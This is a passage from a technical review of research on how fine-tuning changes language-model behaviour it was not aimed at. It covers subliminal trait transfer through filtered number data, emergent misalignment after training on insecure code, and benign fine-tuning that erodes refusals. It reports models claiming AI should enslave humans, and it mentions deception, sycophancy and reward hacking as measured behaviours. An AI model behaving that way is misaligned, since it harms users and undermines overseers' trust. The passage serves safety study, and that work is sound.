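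The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the same weights that changed in the teacher. Suppose an imitated output has gradient $(3,-2)$ and the teacher's change is $(1,1.4)$, so the teacher's output is higher by 0.2. The student's gradient step then has an inner product of $0.04\eta$ with the teacher's change. Adam's early steps change each weight by about the same amount, so they move the student along $(1,-1)$, and the inner product is $-0.4\eta$. LoRA adapters can also reverse the sign, because they restrict the student's changes to a few random directions.

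The standard experiment has an even more basic mismatch with the theorem. Its teacher gets the trait from an instruction, which changes none of the teacher's weights, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the theorem does not cover it. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their trait by fine-tuning, and Cloud and co-authors found that these teachers also transmit it.

Large models have shown the effect least reliably under the conditions closest to the proof. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in Qwen grew and then shrank as they raised the rank of the adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. They trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt present. At the best rank, the students named wolves in 50.4% of answers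 when the test included that prompt, but in only 12.9% when it did not, which is not far above the original model's 8.9%.

However, full fine-tuning can transmit a preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of the base model Pythia-160M with plain stochastic gradient descent, though they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. Whether transfer appears also depends on the set-up. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, but another group, after tuning its training settings, got Llama 3.1 students to name the target animal almost every time. The theorem is compatible with both outcomes because it gives the sign of a small effect but not its size.

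### Distilling a steering vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's hidden activations to shift its behaviour. They propose that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers.

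Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the teacher, they computed the average change that the instruction makes to the activations. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model without any instruction made that model's numbers transmit the trait. For the student, they computed the average change that fine-tuning made to the activations. Adding this vector to the original model substantially raised its preference for the target animal. Resetting the student's activations along the same direction to their original values removed more than half of the student's preference. The vector is therefore a large part of the mechanism but not all of it, as they acknowledge.

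The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that steering could induce in Qwen tended to be the ones its students learned, with a correlation of 0.75. Four preferences that steering could not induce did not transfer at all.

This account is closely related to the theorem. Suppose the teacher is the original model with a small vector $v$ added at one layer, and let $K$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations there. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $Kv$, and imitation pushes the student's activations along $K^\top Kv$. The inner product of this push with $v$ is $\lVert Kv\rVert^2$, a squared norm as in the theorem. Because the argument uses activations in place of weights, the teacher's weights don't need to change. But the student's weights must still change to produce the shift in its activations,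 and Blank and colleagues found that this happened with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues' result contradicts this as a general rule.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree with Blank and colleagues about prompted teachers. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without doing so. The two groups compared the students with different vectors. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction caused on number prompts, while Hadley and Gultepe used the activations from the request "Tell me about" an animal, minus the average over 55 animals. A student could match the first without matching the second. Hadley and Gultepe also report that training only a steering vector on data from prompted teachers failed,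 which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

### Are shared weights necessary?

Hadley and Gultepe also argue that teacher and student must share their initial weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They conclude that accidental structure in the weights links the trait to the numbers, so a student without the same structure could not pick up the trait. This is good evidence that sharing accidental structure strengthens transfer. It does not show that shared initial weights are necessary, because the test does not pair a teacher with a differently initialized student.

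Tang and colleagues made that comparison using families of small base models that differ in their random starting weights, pretraining data order, pretraining text, or size and architecture. They found that a published set of Pythia models meant to have different starting weights in fact shared them, so they retrained two. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal and trained students on its filtered numbers. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student was, and the median gain over a matched control among those students.

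| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

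Chance alone would rarely produce this many successes, so some transfer occurs in every row. The theorem covers only the first row, because it assumes that the teacher and student have the same weights when imitation begins, after pretraining. Two models that started pretraining from the same weights but saw the data in a different order have different weights by then.

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on the same one million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen students did so in 57% to 80%. Each setting had only one random seed.

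Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but they account for most of the effect in the number experiments. Tang and colleagues' strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, so ordinary training might produce smaller gains. They found more consistent transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. But those include the probabilities of animal names, and in one test between two Pythia models of different sizes, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer in one direction.

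Something other than shared weights must carry the remaining signal, possibly how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a sequence. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Different models trained on similar text may share some associations between numbers and animals, but this experiment did not test whether those associations explain the transfer between them.

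### Transfer to related traits

A student can acquire another trait more strongly than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in a category, such as colours, and measured how much each student's log-probability rose for all 30. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of green more than that of emerald. Across 30 combinations of model, data type and training method, some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 678 of 900 cases. Gains were concentrated among related traits, such as similar colours or animals.

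In the linear theory, a student can gain more of another trait than of the teacher's own. Let $g_z$ be the weight change that most directly promotes trait $z$, and suppose the teacher moved a small distance along it. The student's gain in a trait $z'$ is then proportional to $(Jg_{z'})\cdot(Jg_z)$. For the teacher's own trait this is the squared norm in the theorem, $\|Jg_z\|^2$, but for another trait it can be larger, or negative. Suppose the teacher's trait is emerald, $Jg$ has length 1 for emerald and 2 for green, and the cosine between the two is 0.8. The student then gains $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ times as much in green as in emerald.

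Zhao and Zhong also tested what predicts the pattern. One predictor was the effect of adding the teacher's activation shift to the original model. For students trained on sampled numbers, its correlation with the measured gains was 0.80 for colours but only 0.35 for trees. Two other predictors, based on links between particular numbers and particular traits, never had a correlation above 0.28. All the teachers and students shared the same pretrained weights, so it is unclear whether the same clusters would appear with a different model.

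### What a developer can infer

None of these experiments contradicts the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for a small effect. A developer who chooses a teacher from a different model family greatly weakens transfer through numbers but does not rule it out. Even when the teacher and student share weights, a trait may not pass in any noticeable amount, as the convolutional networks and several of the full fine-tuning runs show.

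Estimating the size of the effect requires measuring $J$ and the teacher's change in the actual model. Zhang and Chen did this for their small networks by calculating how much of the trait-related part of the teacher's change is visible in the imitated outputs. The fraction was near zero for the convolutional networks and 0.11 for the narrow fully connected one. This matches the ranking of the measured transfer but understates the 41% that the fully connected network passed on. The calculation requires the gradient of the trait, so a developer can use it only for a trait they already suspect.

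## When fine-tuning changes behaviour it was not aimed at

In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait its teacher already has. Even without such a teacher, ordinary fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model harmful on other subjects, and training on harmless data can undo part of its earlier safety training.

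### Insecure code and answers on other subjects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, the user asked for help with code, and the answer was code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered harmful or illegal advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

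The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for teaching. The vulnerable code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the assistant's answers matters. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

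Other narrow datasets have the same effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, which often contained numbers such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The subliminal learning study *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned teacher model can transmit misalignment even after a filter removes such numbers.

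Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps to see when the effect develops. The insecure-code and secure-code models began to differ in their probability of making misaligned choices after about 40 steps. Their performance on the coding task differed earlier and then kept improving, so stopping early would not reliably produce a model that had learned the task without the side effect. The base version, which had no post-training, also became misaligned, at a higher rate than the post-trained version. But it answered every question with code, so the researchers had to pose the questions as a web-programming task, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

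### An illustration with one shared direction

A kernel model can produce this effect. The calculation below uses invented numbers and is not a model of GPT-4o. The output is the score of a harmful answer minus the score of a harmless one. Two prompts, one about code and one about something else, have feature vectors of length one. Each vector has a component of 0.3 along a shared direction $u$, and their remaining components are orthogonal.

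With a plain kernel, the inner product of the two prompts is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. Fitting the first prompt therefore moves the output on the second by 9% as much. Now suppose pretraining has amplified $u$ with a spike of strength $\chi$, as in the spiked kernel of a wide network. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.09\,(1+\chi)}{1+0.09\,\chi},$$

which is 91% for $\chi=100$. The two prompts are no more alike than before, but almost all of the change that fits the first prompt now lies along the direction they share.

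With many training prompts, the result also depends on what those prompts have in common. If they share only $u$, every example pushes the model along $u$, and the effects of the other components average out. If they also share a direction that the unrelated prompt lacks, such as "this is a coding task", training can fit them along that direction instead. The table gives the change on the unrelated prompt as a percentage of the change on the training prompts. In the last column, each training prompt has a component of 0.8 along this code direction.

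| Spike strength | One training prompt | 100 prompts sharing only $u$ | 100 prompts sharing $u$ and a code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 12% |
| 10 | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 91% | 99.9% | 93% |

With a strong spike, fine-tuning causes broad change even if a narrow solution exists, for the same reason that a diagonal network tends to reuse a pretrained feature rather than grow a new one. A large dataset can still cause broad change without a spike, but only if its examples have nothing narrower in common.

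The illustration also reproduces the effect of format. If the test prompt is phrased as a programming task, giving it a component of 0.4 along the code direction, the plain kernel's 12% rises to 56%. The educational control fits the illustration if the request changes the meaning of the answer. Vulnerable code that a user asked for is a helpful answer, so the model can learn to write it without raising the score of harmful answers.

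However, the illustration assumes the most important facts. The direction $u$, its size in each prompt and the strength of the spike are all given, and "harmful" is the same output on every prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model contains anything like this direction.

### Evidence for and against a shared direction

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as cautious. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.51 across domains, compared with 0.0008 for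 random subspaces. A shared structure therefore existed before the fine-tuning, as the spike assumes. Because the model had already gone through post-training, the experiment cannot show whether pretraining created this structure.

The next test removed the subspace from the activations on every forward pass of a narrow fine-tuning run, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4%. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the subspace matters more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it.

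These results match the illustration, in which deleting $u$ from the features reduces the kernel between the two prompts to zero. But the illustration also implies that the model could still learn the narrow task, because 91% of each training prompt's squared length lies in other directions. In the experiment, the narrow behaviour disappeared too, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf cautions that this score came from the same alignment scale as the main result, so anything that makes answers better in general lowers it. The intervention may have removed a specific route to misalignment, or the model's ability to represent a bad adviser at all.

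A second intervention removed the subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations, so that training could not write along it. This had no effect, with rates of 26.6% and 26.7%. The result is consistent with the illustration, where training changes only how the readout uses $u$, not how strongly the prompts express it. But there are less interesting explanations, such as that the two interventions trained different sets of weights. Nadaf also found that the subspace, when carried over into the weights, overlaps the direction along which misalignment is written no more than expected by chance.

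The educational control was much weaker in this model. The first training step on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the first step on the same code in an educational context. After 375 steps, judged misalignment rates were not in the expected order, at 1.8–5.2% for the insecure-code models and 4.5–8.0% for the educational ones.

Other researchers dispute that one direction explains the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts,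 at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Any kernel account would predict this, with or without a special direction. The stronger objection is that misalignment directions differ between datasets. In an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the direction from training on medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. By contrast, instructing a model to be evil produced harmful answers that did not depend on distance, which Li, Dai and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona.

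The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 after removing the change that any fine-tuning produces. But all three had trained on advice, the format in which Li, Dai and colleagues also found high similarity. A model could contain a persona subspace that spans many domains, as Nadaf's measurements suggest, and training on code could still change the model mainly along other directions.

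*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) predicted each question's harmlessness score from the activations the question produced before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations accounted for 20–50% of the variation in the scores, and the base model's activations predicted the same fraction as the post-trained model's. The rest of the variation presumably depends on the training data, since otherwise the same model would show the same pattern after every fine-tuning run.

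They also varied the learning-rate schedule, but no schedule produced much less broad misalignment while learning the narrow data equally well. A fixed-kernel model behaves this way because the solution it reaches depends on the data and the starting weights, not on the schedule. To rule out subliminal signals from model-written text, Zhang and colleagues trained on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less.

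Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, write that researchers disagree about why the broad generalization happens. They list explanations based on a latent persona, on the intent or context that the data imply, and on properties of the training process. Each explanation rests on a different mix of models, datasets and evaluations, so nobody can test one against another. Their benchmark therefore fine-tunes eight open models on 13 datasets with the same procedure and measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on questions outside the training domain. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions often differed widely across the behaviours. In the illustration, moving one model along a single direction would change all its behaviours in fixed proportions, so it would take several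 shared directions for those proportions to differ between datasets. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be noise.

### Why harmless updates can reach safety behaviour

The second effect can occur without bad examples in the training data. Several groups have found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions or mathematics problems can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. One argument suggests that this should be rare. If safety depends on a few directions in a space of billions of weights, an unrelated update should be almost perpendicular to them. A random update has about one millionth of its squared length in a subspace of 1,000 directions out of a billion.

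Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out perpendicular and not stay so. They define the loss of a safety behaviour as the fall in the average log-probability of the reference answers. Near the aligned weights $\theta^*$, which they assume reproduce those answers' probabilities exactly, this loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

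where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's probabilities on safety prompts. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$ and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. Gradient flow then gives, for short times,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2Hg.$$

The theory has three conditions: $F$ is large only in a few directions, $g$ is nearly perpendicular to those directions, and $Hg$ is not. When all three hold, movement into the sensitive directions grows as $t^2$ and the safety loss grows as $t^4$.

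Two weights are enough to show the mechanism. Let safety depend only on a weight $s$, with loss $50s^2$, and let the fine-tuning loss be $\frac12(b-1)^2+\frac12s^2+0.1\,sb$, starting from $s=b=0$. The first step changes only $b$, so checking it would reveal no threat to safety. Once $b$ has grown, the $0.1\,sb$ term pushes $s$ away from zero. The safety loss is about 0.00001 at time $t=0.1$, 0.035 at $t=1$ and 0.51 at convergence. Removing the $s$ component from every step would prevent this, but removing it from only the first step would not.

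This example is an ordinary linear regression with two slightly correlated inputs, so the effect can occur even when the sensitive directions stay fixed during training. Springer and colleagues argue that these directions do move in real networks, and that even a defence that removes a fixed set of directions at each step would therefore eventually fail.

The theorem describes only the beginning of training. It assumes that the coupling between $Hg$ and the sensitive directions is not zero, so calling the damage inevitable is an overstatement. The proof of the $t^4$ law also has a gap. The lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved. Along this path the distance grows in proportion to $t$, so the error is of order $t^3$, which exceeds $t^4$ at early times. Without a further argument that the error is small, the law does not follow. The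 loss also counts every departure from the reference answers as damage, including a change towards refusing more often.

The experiments test parts of the theory but not the coupling, which Springer and colleagues say would take too much computation. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it, partly because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with these directions. The overlap mostly separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Computing it requires the trained weights, so it can diagnose a finished run but can't predict the outcome from the dataset alone.

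The harm from fine-tuning on benign data also varied. Full fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of a Llama model with three billion weights from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on which of three benign datasets was used. With LoRA, the score was 1.10 for two of the three datasets.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares how much safety a model loses when fine-tuned on different parts of the same benign data. Earlier work had attributed the loss to a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. But randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those selected for high or low conflict, so conflict can cause the loss but is not necessary for it. The paper proposes that the model keeps its internal representation of safety, while fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal.

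### A drift towards the model before safety training

The bending of perpendicular updates does not explain why fine-tuning usually makes models more compliant rather than more cautious. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, propose that benign fine-tuning moves a model back towards the state it would have had as a helpful assistant without safety training. Because nobody can observe that state directly, they trained base models only on helpful conversations as substitutes. They defined the reversion direction as the difference in average activations between a substitute and the safety-trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B, they built nine substitutes from three data sources and found similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.86.

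The direction and the test were fixed before five new fine-tuning runs on general instructions, mathematics and structured text. Net movement along the reversion direction made up 29.5% of the total distance the activations moved, against a 95th percentile of 6.8% in a matched random comparison. Most of the movement was therefore in other directions, but this component was too large to be accidental. The share of harmful answers rose with it, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

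A correlation between two quantities that both rise during training is weak evidence, so Poppi and Lukas also changed the training objective. When they penalized movement along the direction, 5.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were unsafe, compared with 24.6% at the same point in training without the penalty and 2.8% before fine-tuning. Rewarding the movement increased the share of unsafe answers. The same ordering held on average in every model they tested, from 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Penalizing movement along some random directions also helped, but inconsistently, and there was no way to choose a good one in advance.

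Their analysis of next-token probabilities gives a possible reason for the drift. On harmful prompts, moving along the direction makes compliant openings more likely relative to refusals. Every benign example also shows the assistant complying with a request. If benign and harmful requests share a strong feature for being requests, fitting the benign examples will also change the responses to harmful requests, as in the illustration with $u$. Nadaf's measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the first training step on ordinary chat moved the model slightly more directly towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code.

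The illustration also shows how mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can help. Suppose the spike has strength 100, and the data include one harmful prompt whose output must stay unchanged for each benign training prompt. The movement on a new harmful prompt then falls from 91% or more to about 50%. In the experiments, a standard loss of this kind reduced movement along the reversion direction by about 30% in Llama and Qwen, though it was designed without reference to that direction.

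### The rebound force

Under its assumption of a relatively stable kernel, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a formula for how quickly supervised training changes the probability $S$ of an aligned answer. The formula is simplest for one-token answers when every training example acts on the test prompt as though it were the same prompt. Let $q^+$ be the model's distribution over tokens given that the answer is aligned, $q^-$ the distribution given that it is not, and $p$ the distribution of answers in the training data. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $S$ by

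$$\Delta S=\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(q^+-q^-)\cdot p\;-\;S\,\lVert q^+\rVert^2+(1-S)\,\lVert q^-\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on whether the training answers resemble the aligned or the non-aligned ones. The other two make up the rebound force, which does not depend on the data. It arises because the cross-entropy gradient lowers each token's score in proportion to its current probability. If the model puts most of its probability on one aligned answer, the rebound force therefore lowers that answer's score the most.

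Suppose 90% of the answers to a harmful prompt are refusals, and the other 10% are spread evenly over ten tokens. If all the refusals use the same token, $\lVert q^+\rVert^2=1$ and the rebound force is −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, $\lVert q^+\rVert^2=0.1$ and the force is −0.08. With training data that favour neither kind of answer, the single-token refusals begin to erode 11 times as fast as the varied ones.

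This simple formula contains no information about the pretrained model, so "rebound" here does not mean a return to it. With no driving force, $S$ moves towards $\lVert q^-\rVert^2/(\lVert q^+\rVert^2+\lVert q^-\rVert^2)$, which is 50% when both kinds of answer are equally varied and 9% for the single refusal. In the full theory, pretraining can affect the result through the kernel and the two distributions, but the theory does not predict where a particular model will end up.

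The experiments used base models with two to eight billion weights. Models trained on safe answers quickly lost their safety when they were then trained on opposite data, and the same happened in reverse. A few steps of benign training removed most of the emergent misalignment in models that had acquired it. As the formula implies, models trained on uniform refusals reached lower safety rates than models trained on varied ones. They also lost safety faster from the same starting level, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. Variety in safety data therefore seems to make the training more durable, though the uniform and varied datasets may differ in other ways that affect durability. Because of this, and because the two forces are too large to measure in a language model, the paper presents the results only as consistent with its theory.

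Some effects of the first training remain even when behaviour has returned to its starting level. In the paper's experiments, models with about the same score but different amounts of earlier training were trained on the original data again. Those with more earlier training relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was safety, positive sentiment or emergent misalignment. A model whose misalignment has apparently been removed by benign training may therefore be easier to make misaligned than one that was never misaligned, and testing its answers would not reveal the difference.

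## What a theory useful for alignment would have to predict

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment and the erosion of refusals by training models and then testing them. A developer deciding whether to start a fine-tuning run needs to predict such effects beforehand, from the pretrained weights, the dataset and the training settings. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to study how training produces behaviour instead of only examining finished models, and counts forecasting as the first sign of progress. Correcting a run that is going wrong is harder still, as is designing a procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. Scaling laws already forecast the loss of a pretraining run from the model's size and compute budget, but nothing as reliable exists for safety-relevant behaviour.

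The solvable models and the experiments together suggest six things that a useful theory would have to get right.

### Off-target behaviour

Most solvable models predict the loss on the new task, which is a poor guide to harm, as the comparison of insecure-code and secure-code models showed. To test a theory, researchers would choose a set of behaviours in advance, such as refusing harmful requests and deceiving users, and use the theory to forecast how each would change under many fine-tuning datasets. The theory would have to forecast each behaviour separately, because models with the same score on one misalignment test often differ on others.

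The theory would also have to predict harmfulness better than a simple measure, the distance between a test prompt and the training prompts. In the experiments of Li, Dai and colleagues, this distance already predicted harmfulness well, at least for groups of prompts. The test should include datasets that do no damage, since a theory that always predicts damage would not help in choosing between datasets.

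### Which solution training selects

Many functions fit the same training data but disagree on new inputs. To test a theory of which one training selects, one can train a model on data in which two cues usually agree, then see which cue the model follows when they conflict.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with nine billion weights on public preference data and tested it on a benchmark of paired good and bad answers. The model preferred the good answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% of the time when the bad answer was longer or more heavily formatted, which is worse than guessing. Across open preference datasets, the preferred response is the longer one in 56–63% of pairs, so training can turn a mild imbalance into a strong bias. A theory of selection should be able to predict the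 42.4% accuracy from the preference pairs and the pretrained model.

### Whether features are reused, reweighted or new

If fine-tuning reuses a pretrained feature, other behaviours that depend on that feature may change too, and a developer can look for the feature before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the developer cannot find it beforehand, and theories that assume frozen features do not apply.

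Two measurements would help show whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained features or builds new ones. The first is the gap in performance between full fine-tuning and a readout trained on the frozen pretrained features. The readout can reweight those features but cannot build new ones, so the gap shows how much the new features matter. The second is how much learning slows when a suspected feature is deleted from the activations throughout training. It should slow sharply if the model normally reuses that feature, and hardly at all if the model builds its own. The theory would have to predict both the gap and the slowdown. Nadaf's deletion experiment showed that the narrow task needs its own score, separate from the measure of misalignment.

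### Data that the model produces

In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses are the training data, so a theory has to track how the data change as the model learns. The same applies over a longer period when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Biderman and colleagues list as an open question whether training on such text makes biases harder to detect or amplifies them through feedback.

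Suppose each generation of models trains on the previous generation's text, and each round multiplies the odds of some trait by a fixed factor. If 1% of responses initially show the trait and the factor is 1.5, about 37% show it after ten rounds. With a factor of 0.8, the share falls to about 0.1%. A useful theory would have to predict the factor, especially whether it is above one. An experimenter could measure the factor in a single round, then check whether it stays constant over several. For reward hacking, the theory would have to predict how often the model will hack after a given number of training steps, including for hacks too rare to appear in a sample from the base model.

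### What later training can undo

Safety training may suppress a behaviour while leaving the model able to produce it again. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theoretical result that later changes to a model undo alignment fine-tuning far more easily than they undo pretraining. The natural test of a theory is whether it can predict how many steps of later training would bring a suppressed behaviour back to a given rate.

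Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure separately. They pretrained small transformers on 16-token sequences from an artificial grammar. In this grammar, a hidden symbol expands into two lower symbols, each of which expands again, for four levels. Every symbol has six equivalent expansions. They fine-tuned the models on only three of the six and tracked what happened to the other three.

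The model soon stopped generating the deleted expansions, but its hidden representations still encoded them as equivalent to the ones it used, and it could still interpret them in its context to predict the next token. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

The time to suppress the behaviour scales as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation scales as $1/\eta^2$, so cutting the learning rate tenfold makes suppression 10 times slower and erasure 100 times slower. The $1/\eta^2$ scaling is expected if the representation is erased by noise that accumulates over many updates. Weight decay sped up the erasure, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Such a penalty would help a developer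 preserve abilities that the new data do not use, but a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, and not just stop the model from showing it, would want to avoid it.

### Structured data

Most of the exact formulas assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, in which no direction corresponds to a kind of request. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, which does have structure, the time to suppress deleted expansions at level $\ell$ grows as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of expansions kept. With $k=3$, the model takes about five times as long to drop them at the top level as at the bottom. Luo and colleagues explain this with a linear model on fixed features, in which the first gradient step is proportional to the difference between the new and old next-token probabilities. These differences are smaller for rules higher in the hierarchy.

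For natural language, nobody knows which statistics matter. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a largely sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues, reports that there is no satisfying theory of data yet. The nearest candidate it mentions is the single-index model, in which the label depends on only one direction of the input. One can test a proposed list of statistics by generating artificial data that match the real dataset on all of them, then fine-tuning on each dataset. If the side effects differ, the list is incomplete.

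### Forecasts and warnings

These tests all require numerical predictions. Some existing theory offers weaker but still useful results that give reasons to distrust a safety argument. Springer and colleagues can't predict how many refusals a model will lose when it trains on mathematics problems, but they show that updates which start out perpendicular to the safety-relevant directions can become harmful. The theorem on subliminal learning undermines the argument that data are safe once a filter has removed all visible traces of a trait. The three-response example undermines the argument that training a model to prefer refusals can only make it refuse more.

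A very simple model can show that a safety argument is invalid. If all the argument's premises hold in a network with two weights but its conclusion is false there, the argument needs another premise. Forecasting a real network's behavior requires much more, because the theory's assumptions have to hold approximately in that network. For the same reason, a solvable model in which nothing goes wrong provides little reassurance about real networks.

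Warnings about fine-tuning are more useful when they come with something to measure, such as the CHES score for likelihood displacement. A developer can't decide what to do from warnings alone, since heeding all of them would mean never fine-tuning.

### The case that a theory is possible

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, and they want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. Under "useful" they include tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They also expect such a theory to help regulators, who cannot easily regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. And they expect it to test the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained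 networks.

Theorists are optimistic mainly because researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight and gradient during training. The difficulty is that training is complex. One success is a theory of how to scale the learning rate with a network's width, which lets developers tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory predicts a good learning rate for a model that nobody has trained yet, but that is a prediction about training efficiency, not about the model's behaviour.

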